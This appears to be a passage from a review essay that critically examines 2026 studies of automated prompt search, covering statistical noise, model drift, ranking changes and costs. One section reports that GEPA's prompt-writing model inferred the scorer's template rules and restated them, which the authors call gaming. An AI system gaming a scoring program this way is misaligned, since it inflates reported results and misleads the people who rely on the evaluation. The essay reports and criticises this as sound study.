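Yang and Li's tests on real models did not isolate the effect of format. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best example in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. They ran six search methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5. One task, HelpSteer2, required the model to grade a reply against a rubric and return the grades in JSON, a structured data format. The model could do this but wrote prose unless told otherwise. On this task, all six methods improved on the plain prompt, and the best raised the score from 68.0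 to 74.8. The other three tasks accepted free text, and the best gains on them were 1.1, 0.7 and 0.6 points. Across all four tasks, 49% of the 72 searches ended with a prompt that scored below the plain one.

Zhang and colleagues propose a cheap check before a full search. One drafts 10 to 20 prompts, scores them on 20 questions and continues only if the best beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. This separated their one success from their three failures, but luck can easily produce a 2-point lead. Suppose that answers are simply right or wrong, and that each draft differs from the plain prompt on 6% of the questions but is no better. The best of ten drafts would then lead by about

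(0.24 / √20) × 1.54 = 0.083

or 8 points. Here 0.24 is the standard deviation of the differences, and 1.54 is the multiplier for the best of ten. Zhang and colleagues' tasks use graded scores, which probably vary less, so the check may work better there than on a benchmark like GSM8K.

### Strong reasoning models and searches that collapse

Yang and Li mainly tested qwen3.8-flash, a recent reasoning model, with its reasoning on. They tried four search methods: GEPA, ESPO and two that treat a prompt as a set of parts (role, constraints, examples, output rules) and swap the parts. None gave a statistically significant gain on this model.

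The part-swapping search had two starting points. One was the plain prompt. The other was the same prompt after a set of rules had adjusted it to the model's supposed strengths and weaknesses. These are the average scores out of 100 on three business-style tasks:

| Prompt | Financial analysis | Contract extraction | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.7 | 97.7 | 84.4 |
| Hand-written | 66.9 | 97.8 | 84.4 |
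| Search from the plain prompt | 66.6 | 97.7 | 84.4 |
| Search from the adjusted prompt | 30.9 | 70.4 | 77.7 |

On the financial task, three of the five searches that started from the adjusted prompt collapsed to scores of 13 or 14, and the other two reached only 56 and 57. The adjusted prompt was already much worse than the plain one, and the search budget was too small to recover. Yang and Li credit the fixed set of prompt parts with preventing collapse, but the searches from both prompts used that set and differed in whether the starting prompt worked.

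Comparing a method with a failed prompt search can also make the method look more useful than it is. Yang and Li report that reusing a prompt from another task beat a new search by up to 79 points. That gap comes from contract extraction, where the reused prompt scored 97.8 and the new search scored 18.5. The plain prompt scored 97.7, so the reused prompt improved on it by only about a tenth of a point.

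### What a null result on 20 examples can show

The business tasks had 5 examples for development, 8 for validation and 20 for the final test. With 20 test examples, even a useful prompt would rarely produce a significant gain. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. A standard paired test assumes that a useless prompt is as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one. If five answers change and all improve, the two-sided p-value is

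2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.063

which misses the usual 5% threshold. Six improvements and no losses give 0.031. So the new prompt would have to correct at least 6 of the 20 answers, a gain of 30 points, to count as significant.

Seeing no change is also weak evidence that a prompt has no effect. If a prompt would change the outcome on 14% of all possible questions, a sample of 20 still has about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Yang and Li treat differences within 1 point as noise because the same prompt's score varied by about 0.7 points when they repeated it on the same day. That threshold doesn't account for how much the score would change with 20 other examples.

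Their evidence from larger sets is better. If two prompts disagree on 10% of 190 GPQA questions, the 95% interval on the gain is about ± 4.5 points, so the tie on GPQA makes a 10-point gain very unlikely but doesn't rule out a gain of 2 or 3 points. On 60 AIME problems the model got every answer right, so no prompt could have scored higher.

The model behind a service can also change between measurements. Yang and Li ran the same GPQA prompt on the same service twice, 48 hours apart, and accuracy fell from 87.3% to 65.0%. They attribute this to a temporary change on the provider's side. They also found that a commercial gateway had sent some of their GPT-6 requests to a different model during an outage, and they discarded those results. A team that measured its baseline and its searched prompt two days apart could have reported a 22-point gain or loss that the prompt didn't cause.

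### The gain on GPT-6

GEPA produced one large gain in Yang and Li's study, raising GPT-6's score on the financial task from 70.4 to 84.4 (0.14 on the paper's 0-to-1 scale). On the same task, GEPA gained almost nothing with qwen3.8-flash, and ESPO gained nothing with GPT-6.

About a quarter of the gain came from a section of the prompt that restated the scoring rules. GEPA's prompt-writing model received feedback on each part of the score and inferred that the summary had to follow one of two templates and that certain figures needed particular labels. When Yang and Li deleted this section, the score fell to 80.9. They attribute this part of the gain to gaming and the other 10.5 points to clearer instructions about the order of calculations and the meaning of accounting terms.

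Restating the rules is useful if users need the summary in that template, though somebody who knew the requirement could have put it in the first prompt. If only the scoring program needs the template, restating the rules is a cheat, and the gain will disappear in use. The whole result also rests on 20 test examples and one search, so it suggests that free rewriting can find gains on a strong model but doesn't give a reliable estimate of their size.

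### When a search can tell good prompts from bad

Searches fail on some tasks because the differences between prompts are smaller than the noise in their scores. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variation in measured scores into two parts. One is the real difference between prompts. The other comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and is roughly

*p*(1 − *p*) / (*K* × *M*)

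for *K* questions, *M* replies to each, and a chance *p* of a correct reply. With 30 questions, one reply each and *p* = 0.5, this is 0.25 / 30, a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the prompts really differ by only 2 points, a search that keeps the highest score is mostly choosing luck.

Comparing prompts on more questions reduces the noise, but on competition mathematics it also shrinks the real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one problem can hurt on another. Gao and colleagues found that on instruction-following questions, mostly the same prompts did well from one question to the next. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without a built-in reasoning mode, GEPA raised accuracy on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, from 35.0% to 39.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39.5%. On the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2025, the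 model scored 47.0% before any search, 46.9% with GEPA's prompt and 47.2% after reinforcement learning.

Training on only two AIME problems from 2024, chosen because prompts differed most on them, then raised accuracy on AIME 2025 to 54.0%. The search found a stronger chain-of-thought prompt for a model that needed one, telling it to think aloud at length, including doubts and dead ends, without skipping steps. The result depends heavily on the choice of problems. Training on another pair gave 50.1%, and training on one particular problem gave 45.0%, below the starting point. The gain on a smaller model was at most 1.4 points.

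Better scores on the training questions may also fail to carry over to new requirements. In Chen's audit, the control's best IFBench prompt scored 96.7% on the validation questions and 51.5% on the test. Luck in choosing the best prompt is unlikely to explain this 45-point gap. IFBench deliberately tests kinds of constraint that its training questions do not contain, so the search probably tuned the prompt to requirements that the test did not include.

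### Tuning a prompt for each model

The strongest case for prompt search is in comparing models. If every model gets the same prompt, a model that handles it poorly looks worse than it is. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models on eight tasks, tuned the prompt for each model and ranked them again. Three tasks were public benchmarks and five came from SAP, the business software company where most of the team works.

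They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Five models make ten pairs, and each pair that changes order lowers the figure by 0.2. The average was 0.23 when they tuned only the instruction, and 0.36 on the three public benchmarks when they also tuned worked examples. That means three or four pairs in ten changed order. On GSM8K, the tuning also changed which model came first:

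| Model | Before tuning | After tuning the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| B | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| C | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| D (8 billion parameters) | 81.3% | 93.0% |
| E | 81.3% | 88.7% |

Testing with a fixed prompt clearly understated the accuracy of these models. With a tuned prompt, model D gained 35 correct answers out of 300, which is too many to be chance. Part of the gain came from the answer format. The scoring program took the last number in a reply, so when D correctly wrote that Tom had 91 trees left after 10 years, the program read the answer as 10. The tuned prompt asked for the final answer at the end. Similar faults probably explain the other large gains. On a task of extracting data from delivery notes, model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, and one of its replies to the old prompt contained empty values. Model A rose from 66.4% to 96.8% on OpenbookQA, a science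 quiz.

The low correlations are weaker evidence. Before tuning, all five models were within 4.3 points of each other on GSM8K, about the margin of error of a single score, so their original order was close to arbitrary. Model C fell from first place to last on a task with only 74 test questions and GPT-4o as the grader. Another task had 56 examples in all, and its test included examples that the search had already used. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search once and tested no reasoning models. They could not name the five models, all from 2024, so nobody else can repeat the experiment. Their detailed results also list the same figures for MMLU as for GSM8K in three of four columns, so readers cannot check the MMLU scores.

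Rewording a prompt can change a ranking of models just as much. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scored four models with five untuned paraphrases of one prompt, and on a reading task the correlation between the rankings was 0.18. Aali and colleagues also saw rankings change on five of seven benchmarks, but they gave each model whichever prompt scored best on the test.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 559 chess puzzles, with either a one-line instruction or a prompt from one of six searches, each repeated three times. Four of the models improved significantly with at least one search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from 26.3% to 33.9% and passed GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, which had started about 5 points ahead. Only those 2 of the 28 pairs of models changed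 order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.86. The models were much further apart in accuracy than Sadjoli and colleagues' five, so small gains could not reorder them.

The chess results also fit the earlier evidence on reasoning models. Before any search, Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per move, Muse Spark about 8,200 and Flash Lite 14. Luna and Muse Spark did not gain significantly from the search. The best prompt for Flash Lite lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models, so a prompt tuned for one model can be a poor choice for comparing several. The prompts that raised puzzle scores did not significantly improve the models' moves in actual games.

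### Which changes help which tasks

A search is more promising if the kind of edit it tends to make suits the task. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* examines 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 searches on 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity, and a program looked for typical phrases in the added text. The analysis then compared the gain after edits that added a feature with the gain after edits that did not, and adjusted for differences in the earlier prompts. Four associations survived a correction for the many comparisons:

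| Change to the prompt | Task | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to monitor or check one's own reasoning | Sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of words | +6.2 points |
| Redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential tasks | −6.0 points |
| General orders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

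Asking for brevity lowered accuracy on logic tasks, perhaps because short replies leave out steps the model needs. The loss on arithmetic is less general than it looks. Before adjustment, it was about 28 points on MultiArith but 2 on GSM8K, where only 14 edits asked for brevity. Accuracy on these arithmetic tasks was also near its ceiling, so an edit could lower it far more than raise it.

These associations between edits and results do not prove that the edits caused the results. A search often changes several things at once, and it may add a warning because the model has just made mistakes. The findings for sequential tasks may also rest largely on a single dataset. Still, the associations are a reason to read a searched prompt before using it and to test whether it works as well without its general warnings, which are easy to delete.

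### The cost after the search ends

The search is often cheap. Chen's GEPA searches cost an average of $11.34 per benchmark, including the final test, compared with $7.70 for the control. Using the resulting prompt can cost more. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts came to 2,105 tokens and the control's to 591. At the prices Chen used, the extra tokens would cost about $600 per million questions.

With an agent, a new prompt can also change how much the model reads. Lumer and colleagues used about 40 million tokens for one prompt search on their research agent. The new prompt led the agent to retrieve more documents, which added about 47,000 tokens (32%) per question. After about 850 questions, the extra reading would have used more tokens than the search. The agent's score rose from 0.593 to 0.705 on 96 new questions about the topics it was tuned on, and replies took no longer in a small check of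 six questions. For a research report that someone will rely on, the higher score is probably worth the extra tokens.
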